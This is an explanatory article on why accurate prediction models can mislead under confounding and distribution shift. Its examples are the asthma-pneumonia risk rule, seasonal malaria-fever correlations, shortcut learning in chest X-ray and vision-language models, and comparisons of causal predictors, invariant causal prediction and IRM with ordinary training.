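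The project had been considering neural networks, its most accurate models, for a clinical trial. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On another pneumonia dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. But on the 14,199 records, the neural networks' lead was only about 0.02, so giving them up would have reduced accuracy only slightly there.

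If the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks had surely learned it too. The researchers could have fixed that, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody could have seen this by looking at 600 weights. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it.

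The model that Caruana and colleagues trained in 2015 was designed to combine accuracy with this kind of visibility. It computes a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one finding raises or lowers the risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model has 46 terms for single findings and ten for pairs, and doctors can view each one as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, as asthma did, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both patterns, even though some of its models were readable.

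A readable model helps only if somebody notices that something looks wrong. The asthma rule contradicted what doctors believed, but a distorted pattern that agreed with medical opinion could easily have gone unnoticed. Repairing the model also takes judgement. An expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show by how much. If someone removes asthma and retrains the model, related findings such as wheezing may partly take its place. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining graphs can change in this way and that their model is still based on correlation.

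### Was intensive care the reason?

The intensive-care explanation was the doctors' informed guess. According to a later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors said after some thought that the rule was probably a true pattern, because most asthma patients with pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital or even intensive care. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

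Selection could also produce the pattern, because everyone in the database was a hospital patient. If doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, but others only when it was severe, then admission was a collider (asthma → admission ← severity). Among hospital patients, those with asthma would then have had milder pneumonia and died less often, even if their treatment was no better than anyone else's. None of the 46 findings covers treatment, so the models' data can't show how much each explanation contributed.

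Cooper and colleagues describe the findings in their data as findings at initial presentation, but the database recorded the most abnormal values from the first 48 hours in hospital. Some of those values may be effects of treatment or signs that a patient was already dying. A doctor deciding whether to admit somebody wouldn't have them yet.

The rule is true under all of these explanations. When hospitals admitted and treated patients as they did in 1988, those with asthma died less often. An insurer would have been right to use that fact to forecast deaths under the same practices, and it was dangerous only if hospitals took it as a reason to change them.

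### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

A risk model estimates P(death | x), the probability of death for patients with findings x under whatever care such patients have been getting. A doctor deciding between home and hospital needs the difference between two other probabilities:

P(death | do(home), x) − P(death | do(hospital), x)

Suppose a hospital has always admitted everyone with pneumonia. The numbers below are invented.

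| Patients | Deaths if treated in hospital (on record) | Deaths if sent home (never observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 5 | 30 |
| 100 without asthma | 11 | 13 |

A perfect risk model trained on the hospital's records would estimate the risk of death at 5 per cent for patients with asthma and 11 per cent for the others. Suppose the hospital has only 100 beds for 100 patients with asthma and 100 without. If it sends home the lower-risk group, 30 patients with asthma and 11 others will die, a total of 41. If it sends home the patients without asthma instead, 18 will die in total. Hospital care saves 25 of the patients with asthma and 2 of the others, but the records do not show this difference because every patient in them was treated in hospital.

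The researchers of the 1990s knew about this gap. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both wrote that they had to assume that patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at very low risk at home. If the doctors were right about asthma, that assumption is false for patients with asthma. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have supplied the missing data, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

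In this example, a hospital that monitored the model's accuracy would notice the mistake. Once the patients with asthma go home, the group with the lower predicted risk dies more often, and the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.35.

But harm doesn't always show up this way. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that uses the tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and decides to treat only patients with a good outlook. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier, but they also respond better to radiation.

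Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. With fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive if treated and 20 per cent if not. The model correctly predicts 70 and 40 per cent, so the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours. Of every 100 patients who have them, 20 more now die within six months. Yet the model seems to have improved to anyone monitoring its AUC, which rises from 0.65 to 0.75 if the two groups are the same size. The AUC rises because the patients with the worse prediction now do even worse.

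The opposite can happen with a helpful model. Suppose doctors start giving an effective drug, which nobody received before, to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. The drug will prevent many of the predicted heart attacks, which will make the model look less accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore object to the common advice to monitor a model and update it when its accuracy declines.

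They also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for decisions, because it can stay well calibrated only if using it changes nobody's outcome. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, 20 per cent of the patients it gives a 20 per cent risk have the outcome.

The proofs cover a simple situation with one yes-or-no feature, one treatment and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. They show that accurate models can cause harm that goes undetected, but not how often this happens in hospitals. In simulations, some models were harmful and had a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme. Doctors also do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor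 prognosis from treatment that doctors expect to be futile, but the paper gives no evidence that the score has harmed anyone.

Cooper and colleagues had proposed a more direct test in 1997. Randomly chosen clinicians would have access to the program when deciding where to treat pneumonia patients, and the others would not. If the first group's patients did at least as well and more of them were treated at home, that would be evidence that the program was useful.

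## Which correlations fail when conditions change

In the Burkina Faso clinics, 64 per cent of patients with a fever had malaria parasites at the end of the rains, but 22 per cent did at the end of the dry season. Each season is a different *domain*, a setting in which people collect data. A hospital or a country can also be a domain. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people later use it on. Whether a correlation still holds after a shift depends on which part of the process that produces the data has changed.

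### Changes in causes and changes in mechanisms

Since malaria causes fever, a natural way to write the probability of each combination of the two is

P(M, F) = P(M) × P(F | M)

P(M) is how common infection is, which depends largely on mosquitoes. P(F | M) is how often people with and without an infection have a fever, which depends on how their bodies respond to parasites and on other illnesses. Dry weather reduces the number of mosquitoes but doesn't change the immune system, so P(M) can fall while P(F | M) stays the same. In the other split, P(F) × P(M | F), both factors change when there are fewer mosquitoes, because they don't correspond to separate processes.

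*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this by assuming that P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause), so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. The assumption is plausible for many physical and biological processes, but less so for malaria over long periods, because people become more immune where infection is common.

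In the table, X stands for a model's input and Y for the label it predicts.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) | A model predicts fever from infection, and infection becomes rarer |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) | A model predicts infection from fever, and infection becomes rarer |
| Mechanism change | P(effect ∣ cause) | P(cause) | People lose their immunity, so more infections bring on a fever |

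The same change can be covariate shift for one model and label shift for another. When infection becomes rarer, the inputs change for a model that predicts fever from infection, and the labels change for a model that predicts infection from fever.

Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. Reddy and colleagues trace shifts to changes in unobserved variables. If such a variable directly affects only the inputs, or only the label, one of the conditional probabilities stays fixed. If it affects both, all the probabilities in the table can change at once. For example, the weather could affect both malaria, through mosquitoes, and the number of people who catch other infections.

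### Predicting a cause from its effects

Predicting infection from fever is *anti-causal prediction*, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that this is very common in machine learning. For instance, a program that reads a handwritten 7 uses the marks on the page to predict what caused them, the writer's intention to write a 7.

Under their assumption, predictions from cause to effect should hold up better when the cause becomes more or less common. The clinic records fit this:

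| Share of patients | Rainy season | Dry season | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish, among the infected | 57% | 47% | −10 |
| Feverish, among the uninfected | 31% | 36% | +5 |
| Infected, among those with fever | 64% | 22% | −42 |
| Infected, among those without fever | 37% | 15% | −22 |

A model that predicts an effect can still fail under a covariate shift. A model trained mostly on light infections might fit them well with a straight line but be badly wrong about heavy ones, even if the biology is the same everywhere.

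A clinic also can't avoid the problem by predicting only effects from causes, because a nurse can measure a temperature immediately but wants to know about the infection, which is the cause. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, note that if all the inputs are effects of the label, a model restricted to the label's causes has no inputs to use. They also note that no model can be robust to every shift, since for any model someone could construct a domain where it does badly.

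### Using the rainy-season records in the dry season

If the only thing that changed between seasons were the share of infected patients, Bayes' rule would give the correct dry-season prediction. With the rainy-season fever rates and the dry-season share of infected patients, which was 18 per cent, it gives

P(M = 1 | F = 1) = (0.57 × 0.18) / (0.57 × 0.18 + 0.31 × 0.82) ≈ 0.29

The true figure was 22 per cent, so the correction removes 35 of the 42 points of error. Replacing the other rainy-season numbers one at a time accounts for the rest:

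| Numbers used | Predicted share infected, among patients with fever |
|---|---|
| Everything from the rainy season | 63.9% |
| Dry-season share of infected patients | 28.5% |
| Also the dry-season fever rate among the infected | 24.5% |
| Also the dry-season fever rate among the uninfected | 21.8% |

The fever rate among infected people fell mainly because "infected" covers anyone with parasites, from a few to a dangerous number. Among infected patients with a fever, the median parasite count was 5,200 per microlitre of blood in the rainy season and 360 in the dry season.

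We can roughly check this explanation using Bisoffi and colleagues' counts of patients at different parasite densities, which exclude those whose fever had gone by the time they reached the clinic. Among the remaining infected patients, 73 per cent had a fever in the rainy season and 56 per cent in the dry season. If each of the study's four density levels had kept its rainy-season fever rate, and only the mix of light and heavy infections had changed, the dry-season figure would have been 59 per cent. Lighter infections therefore account for about 13 of the 17 percentage points. The relationship between parasite density and fever changed much less between seasons than the relationship between simply being infected and fever.

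Rapid malaria tests show the same pattern. They detected 94 per cent of infections in feverish patients in the rainy season and 86 per cent in the dry season. But for infections of up to 400 parasites per microlitre, they detected 76 per cent in both seasons. Uninfected people can also test positive if they have recently recovered, because the tests detect a parasite protein that can stay in the blood for weeks after successful treatment. Among feverish patients in whom the microscopists found no parasites, 22 per cent tested positive in the rainy season and 10 per cent in the dry season.

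It's less clear why fever became more common among the uninfected. Other illnesses may have been more widespread in the dry season, or fewer people with minor complaints may have come to the clinics.

The correction also requires knowing how common infection is in the new season. A clinic with thermometers but no blood tests could try to estimate this from the share of patients with a fever, which was 38 per cent in the dry season. If the rainy-season fever rates still held, 26 per cent of patients would have to be infected to produce that many fevers, but the true figure was 18 per cent. Using 26 per cent in Bayes' rule predicts that about 40 per cent of feverish patients are infected. That is much better than 64 per cent but still far from the true 22 per cent, because modest changes in the two fever rates caused a large error in the estimated share of patients infected.

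Schölkopf and colleagues argue that unlabelled data like these temperatures can help with anti-causal prediction but not with causal prediction. The distribution of an effect reflects both the cause and the mechanism, while the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism. They found support for this in the results of three earlier studies and ran no new experiments.

### Treating every fever as malaria

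For years, health workers in Africa followed World Health Organization (WHO) advice to give antimalarial drugs to any child with a fever. The advice depended on the same correlation. It made sense while malaria caused a large share of fevers, but that share was falling.

D'Acremont, Lengeler and Genton (2010), in *Reduction in the proportion of fevers associated with Plasmodium falciparum parasitaemia*, reviewed 39 studies from 16 African countries, covering almost 43,000 patients with suspected malaria. The median share of patients with parasites was 44 per cent in studies up to 2000 and 22 per cent in later ones. Some of the drop could reflect differences between the clinics studied, but the share fell in almost every subgroup, apart from data collected in the dry season. In Tanzania, the share among young children in the rainy season fell from 81 per cent in the late 1980s to 21 per cent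 in 2005. The reviewers attribute the decline mainly to malaria control, which expanded greatly after 2000.

The seasons differed even more than the periods did, with a median of 37 per cent in the rainy season and 5 per cent in the dry season.

A clinic that treats every fever as malaria without testing has no labels showing which patients had the disease, so its staff can't tell from its records that the correlation between fever and malaria has weakened. D'Acremont, Lengeler and colleagues (2009), in *Time To Move from Presumptive Malaria Treatment to Laboratory-Confirmed Diagnosis and Treatment*, argued that treating every fever as malaria had become dangerous because health workers who give an antimalarial are less likely to look for another treatable illness. Opponents replied that rapid tests performed less well in ordinary clinics and that a missed case of malaria could kill a young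 child.

In March 2010, the WHO extended its test-before-treatment advice to children under five. Bisoffi and colleagues were cautious about the change. They estimated that after a negative test, the chance that malaria was causing a fever was almost zero in the dry season, but 16 per cent for infants in the rainy season. They thought that the best policy might differ between seasons, but that it was unrealistic to ask health workers to switch twice a year.

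### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

The correlation between fever and malaria varies, but it has a biological basis. Other correlations exist only because of how someone assembled a dataset. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent. The model will learn to predict high ratings from words typical of horror films, and it will overrate ordinary horror films.

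In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied shortcuts in 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but in 1.2 per cent from the NIH and 1.0 per cent from Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and measured the networks' accuracy by the AUC.

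| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC on X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored very well on their combined X-rays, but its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined score is higher because, in the combined data, the hospital is a strong predictor of the diagnosis. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80 per cent of those without. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without looking at any lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

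Another network, trained to identify where X-rays came from, was correct for more than 99.9 per cent of those from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Networks could also identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray. Pneumonia is more common among patients in some departments than in others, so the same shortcut can arise within one hospital.

A network can recognise a hospital, but a pneumonia detector may not use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built several training sets of the same size and with the same overall share of pneumonia. Pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals in one set and far more common at one of them in the others. When the difference was roughly tenfold, the networks did better than the one trained on the balanced set on new X-rays from the two hospitals, but not on X-rays from Indiana. Since the sets differed mainly in how strongly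 the hospital predicted the disease, the extra accuracy at the two hospitals most likely came from recognising the hospital.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers often got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of the letters marking a patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

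The networks did very well on new X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on X-rays from other sources, even though their positive and negative examples came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images. They swapped the left-or-right markers between an X-ray of a Covid-19 patient and one of a patient without the disease. The predicted odds of Covid-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had such a large effect. Swapping the markers is an intervention, because it changes the marker and leaves the lungs as they were. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised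 the predicted odds.

Better data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. These differences did not appear in the same tests on three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

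More recent systems learn from images and text together, often X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. This gives them more to learn from but can also create new shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) points out that a hospital's images and reports may share features specific to that hospital.

Visible signs of treatment can give a model a shortcut. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. A model that looks for the tube will recognise patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and miss those who most need a diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a study in which six models that had learned to match images with text all did better on X-rays with drains than on those without. In the paper's own experiments, simple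 classifiers trained on the outputs of 17 internal components of MedCLIP, a medical model of this kind, revealed signs of shortcut learning at several depths in the network.

A model may also rely on the image less than its accuracy suggests. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with publicly available weights on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They kept each question the same but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A system that was right about the original X-ray should change its answer if the new one reversed the correct answer, and keep it otherwise. A perfect system would therefore score 100 and 0 per cent in the middle columns of the table.

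| Model | Right answers changed when the correct answer flipped | Right answers changed when the correct answer stayed the same | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 54% | 22% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 26% | 65% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 54% | 24% | 58% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15% | 14% | 47% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed, and it kept 87 per cent of its right answers when the researchers replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. The other three models do use the image, but about half of their originally correct answers stayed the same after those answers had become wrong.

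A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 55 per cent, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. It scored 92 per cent on a group of 452 questions where the finding was always present, and where a system can therefore do well by tending to say yes.

Lotfinia and colleagues also had two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists were right 86 and 82 per cent of the time, while the systems scored between 50 and 73 per cent. The systems' errors therefore can't all be due to unclear images or bad labels.

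### Does scale solve the problem?

Models that are more accurate in the domain they were trained on are often more accurate in new domains too. Zech and colleagues' three networks rank in the same order of accuracy on X-rays from Indiana as on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison on 16 datasets in which models using all available features did better than models using only likely causes, both in the training domain and in new ones. One likely reason is that many features are useful in more than one place. For example, a better detector of cloudy patches in the lungs should help in both New York and Indiana. If larger models and datasets improve such detectors, they should improve accuracy in both places.

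The pattern does not hold when the extra accuracy comes from a shortcut. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, making pneumonia more common in one hospital's data improved results on X-rays from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana. The network with the best score on X-rays from its training hospitals also had the largest gap between that score and its Indiana score, at 0.116, compared with 0.025 for the network trained only on the NIH's X-rays.

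As with other kinds of confounding, more data from the same hospitals would not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. Data from more hospitals are more promising, because a mark that predicts disease in one hospital may not predict it in another. The network trained on two hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the margins of error on the three scores overlap.

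Size alone didn't determine the results of the 2026 tests either. Mistral, with 119 billion adjustable numbers, had the lowest accuracy of the five models in the table, while MedGemma, with only 4 billion, really used the image. The models also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, and it doesn't include the strongest commercial systems. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of Italian medical questions that included a large commercial model, GPT-4o. Replacing the image with a blank lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 25 per cent and that of three other models by less than 10 per cent. GPT-4o apparently relied on the images more than the others did, although a drop in accuracy doesn't show which part of an image a model was using.

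Good results in a new hospital don't rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even in hospitals they were not trained on, networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or back to front. If men are more likely than women to have Covid-19 in both the training hospitals and the new one, a network could use sex to predict the disease and still pass a test on outside data. The correlation would fail only in a hospital where that difference was smaller or reversed.

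## Whether predictors built on causes work better in new settings

The share of feverish patients who had malaria fell in the dry season mainly because fever is an effect of infection, and infection had become rarer. One response is to drop features that are effects of the variable being predicted and use a *causal predictor*, a model that uses only the variable's causes. To predict malaria infection, it would use a patient's exposure to infectious mosquitoes but not their temperature. Under certain conditions, a causal predictor provably has the smallest possible worst-case error in new domains. But in most comparisons on real data, models using every available feature have done at least as well.

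### The argument for using only causes

A change of domain usually alters only some mechanisms. If the mechanism that produces Y, the variable we want to predict, stays the same, then cases with the same values of all Y's direct causes have the same distribution of Y in every domain, however the other variables change. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) traces this idea to economists of the 1940s, who called it autonomy. The paper warns that this stability can disappear if a model omits a direct cause or replaces it with an indirect one.

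The Burkina Faso records show how this can happen. Infected patients had fewer parasites in the dry season than in the rainy season. A model trained on rainy-season records that used only whether patients were infected, and not how many parasites they had, would have predicted too many fevers among infected patients in the dry season.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the formal result behind the argument. The proof is short when the target is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise:

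Y = θ · x + noise

Here x is the list of features and θ is the list of their true weights, which are zero for every feature that isn't a direct cause. A model predicts w · x, using weights w of its own. If someone sets the features to the values a, the model's average squared error is

((θ − w) · a)² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the noise. If w = θ, the error is σ² for every choice of a. For any other w, some choice of a makes the error as large as you like. The causal weights therefore have the smallest worst-case error, which makes them *minimax optimal*.

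This result holds only if the features include every direct cause of Y, Y's own mechanism stays the same in the new domain, and the changes to the features can be arbitrarily large. When the changes are small, the causal predictor's error is still σ², but another model may do much better.

An example from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gives an idea of how much better. In it, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so we can think of X₁ as exposure to mosquitoes, Y as the number of parasites and X₂ as temperature, all on arbitrary scales:

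X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A model that uses only X₁ learns a weight of 1 in each. A model trained on both features in the pooled data predicts 0.06 X₁ + 0.94 X₂. The table gives the two models' squared errors in a new domain with σ² = 10.

| What has happened to X₂ | Error using X₁ only | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
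|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.9 |
| Its noise has 10 times the variance | 10 | 8.8 |
| Its noise has 20 times the variance | 10 | 17.6 |
| Someone holds it at 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| Someone holds it at 100 | 10 | 8,808 |

When nothing has changed, ignoring the effect makes the error eleven times larger. The causal predictor has the smaller error only after a drastic change, such as when a drug keeps everyone's temperature at the same level. The minimax result protects against unlimited changes, like the one in the last row.

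### Invariant causal prediction

To build a causal predictor, someone has to know which features are causes. Peters and colleagues proposed a method for finding them, invariant causal prediction, which runs the argument backwards. If the full set of direct causes has a stable relationship with the target, then a set of features whose relationship with the target changes between domains can't be the full set. The method has four steps:

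1. Divide the data by domain. Nobody has to know what differs between the domains, as long as it isn't the target's own mechanism.
2. For every possible set of features, test whether a single formula, with the same weights and the same distribution of leftover errors, fits all the domains.
3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the features that belong to every set that passed.

If the test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5 per cent of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95 per cent of the time. Whenever the true set passes, it contains every feature the method reports. The risk of reporting even one false cause is therefore at most 5 per cent, provided that the target's mechanism is the same everywhere and no hidden variable affects both the target and the features.

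Suppose the clinics in Burkina Faso had also recorded recent exposure to infectious mosquitoes, and that in both seasons 60 per cent of exposed patients and 10 per cent of unexposed patients were infected. Suppose also that 78 per cent of patients were exposed in the rainy season and 16 per cent in the dry season. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the real shares of infected patients, which were 49 per cent in the rainy season and 18 per cent in the dry season. The table combines the invented figures with the real fever rates, assuming that exposure affects fever only through infection.

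| Features | Group of patients | Infected, rainy season | Infected, dry season | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 49% | 18% | No |
| Fever | Those with fever | 64% | 22% | No |
| Exposure | Those exposed | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Exposure and fever | Those exposed, with fever | 73% | 66% | No |

With enough records, only the set containing exposure alone passes. With fewer, the test might miss the seven-point difference in the last row, and that set would pass too. The method would still report only exposure, because exposure is the only variable in both sets.

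The same caution means the method often returns nothing. If the domains are identical, every set passes, including the empty one, so no feature belongs to all of them. If the clinics had not recorded exposure, no set would pass. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that in practice the method often finds few or no causes, for instance when the domains are too similar or a hidden variable confounds the target. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature, so thirty features give more than a billion sets to test.

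### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing sets of features makes little sense for photographs, because an individual pixel doesn't cause anything interesting. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a network that learns to recognise cows by green pastures and camels by desert, and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. If the background is green in 80 per cent of the cow photographs from one country and 90 per cent of those from another, the difference suggests that the link between cows and grass is unreliable. Researchers usually discard this information by shuffling all their data together.

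Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the domains separate and trains a network to compute new features from the raw input. It looks for features for which the same final step, from features to prediction, is the best possible one in every domain. Solving this problem exactly is difficult, so Arjovsky and colleagues minimise a simpler quantity:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

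Φ is the network's output, Rₑ is its average error in domain e, and w is a number that multiplies every output. If making all the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some domain, the slope of that error with respect to w isn't zero, and training adds a penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, the causal model, which uses only X₁, has a slope of zero in both domains. The model trained on the pooled data has slopes of about +0.59 and −0.59, because its predictions are slightly too large in one domain and slightly too small in the other. But its errors are so much smaller that the causal model scores better only when λ exceeds about 41.

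Arjovsky and colleagues also introduced a test with coloured digits, which *Fishr* (2021) describes in detail. A network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is between 0 and 4 or between 5 and 9. The experimenters flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads every shape perfectly is right 75 per cent of the time. They also colour the digits red or green. The colour matches the label for 90 per cent of the images in one training domain and 80 per cent in the other, but for only 10 per cent in the test domain. Following the colour gives 85 per cent accuracy in training and 10 per cent in the test. Ordinary training favours colour, and IRM is supposed to make the network ignore it.

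IRM can pass this test, but only with careful tuning. The original settings came from a random search over 50 trials and include a penalty weight (λ) of about 91,000 that takes effect after 190 training steps. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original version worked only when the penalty increased at around 200 to 300 steps, and that no timing worked well on an extended version of the task. Batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the signals inside a network, made the method reliable on the original task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes failures on other variants of the task. These failures were more visible when colour, not shape, was the stable clue.

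Tuning is a problem because researchers normally choose settings by measuring accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. On such data, a network that does not use colour scores ten points lower than one that does, so the usual procedure would discard the network that IRM is designed to find.

Nastl and Hardt credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with identifying major failure cases of IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). One weakness is that IRM's formula adds only one condition for each training domain, that its slope should be zero. With two domains and hundreds of features, a great many models satisfy every condition, and most of them are not causal.

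Kostin and colleagues give another example of failure, in which the training domains differ only in the typical value of one cause. The relationship between the target and all the features together is then the same in every training domain, so IRM does not reject any feature and produces the same model as ordinary training. If one of the target's effects shifts later, that model can be badly wrong.

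### Tests on images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the inventors of IRM, later built DomainBed, a benchmark that compares, under the same conditions, methods for generalizing to new domains. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they reported that no method, including IRM, beat ordinary training by a significant margin. They said improvement had proved difficult on these datasets but did not claim it was impossible, and they stressed that new methods should be compared with a well-tuned ordinary network.

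*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists DomainBed results for six image collections. Ordinary training averaged 70.9 per cent accuracy and IRM 70.6 per cent. IRM did slightly better on photographs of wild animals in unfamiliar places (47.6 against 46.1 per cent) and worse on pictures of household and office objects (64.3 against 66.5 per cent). On the coloured digits, the two methods' averages over the test domains differed by half a point.

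*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) reports that the accuracy of ordinary training, IRM and four other methods falls to around 10 per cent in DomainBed's version of the reversed-colour test. The paper's own method reaches 76 per cent, as high as perfect shape recognition would score.

Their method assumes that the label's mechanism is fixed but allows a hidden common cause of the input and the label to vary between domains. In their example, panels of people answer moral questions. A given person would answer a question the same way on any panel, but the panels attract different people, and different people choose different questions. A model can split its prediction into a guess about who is answering and a rule for how that person would answer. Training keeps the rule fixed and uses an adversary to vary the guess, so that the model learns to do well in the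 worst plausible case. On more realistic images, where the assumption is approximately true, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim claim only that their results are competitive.

### Sixteen tasks with real records

The original argument is hard to test on images because nobody can say which pixels are causes. Nastl and Hardt used tables of data about people, including their age, education and habits, for which research on causes is available. They chose 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, so they could train a model on some and test it on another.

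They sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affected the target and it was hard to argue that the target affected it. The "arguably causal" features were these plus any that plausibly affected the target or might both affect it and be affected by it. Anti-causal features were clear effects of the target.

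In the diabetes task, for example, the model predicts whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt classed sex, education, marital status and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity and diet as only arguably causal, because people often change their eating habits after a diagnosis and insulin treatment can cause weight gain. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal.

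| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

The main results come from about 42,000 models of many kinds, including neural networks and gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. In all 16 tasks, the best models using all the features were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as the best models using only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models using the arguably causal features also did better than those using the strictly causal ones in every task. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everybody.

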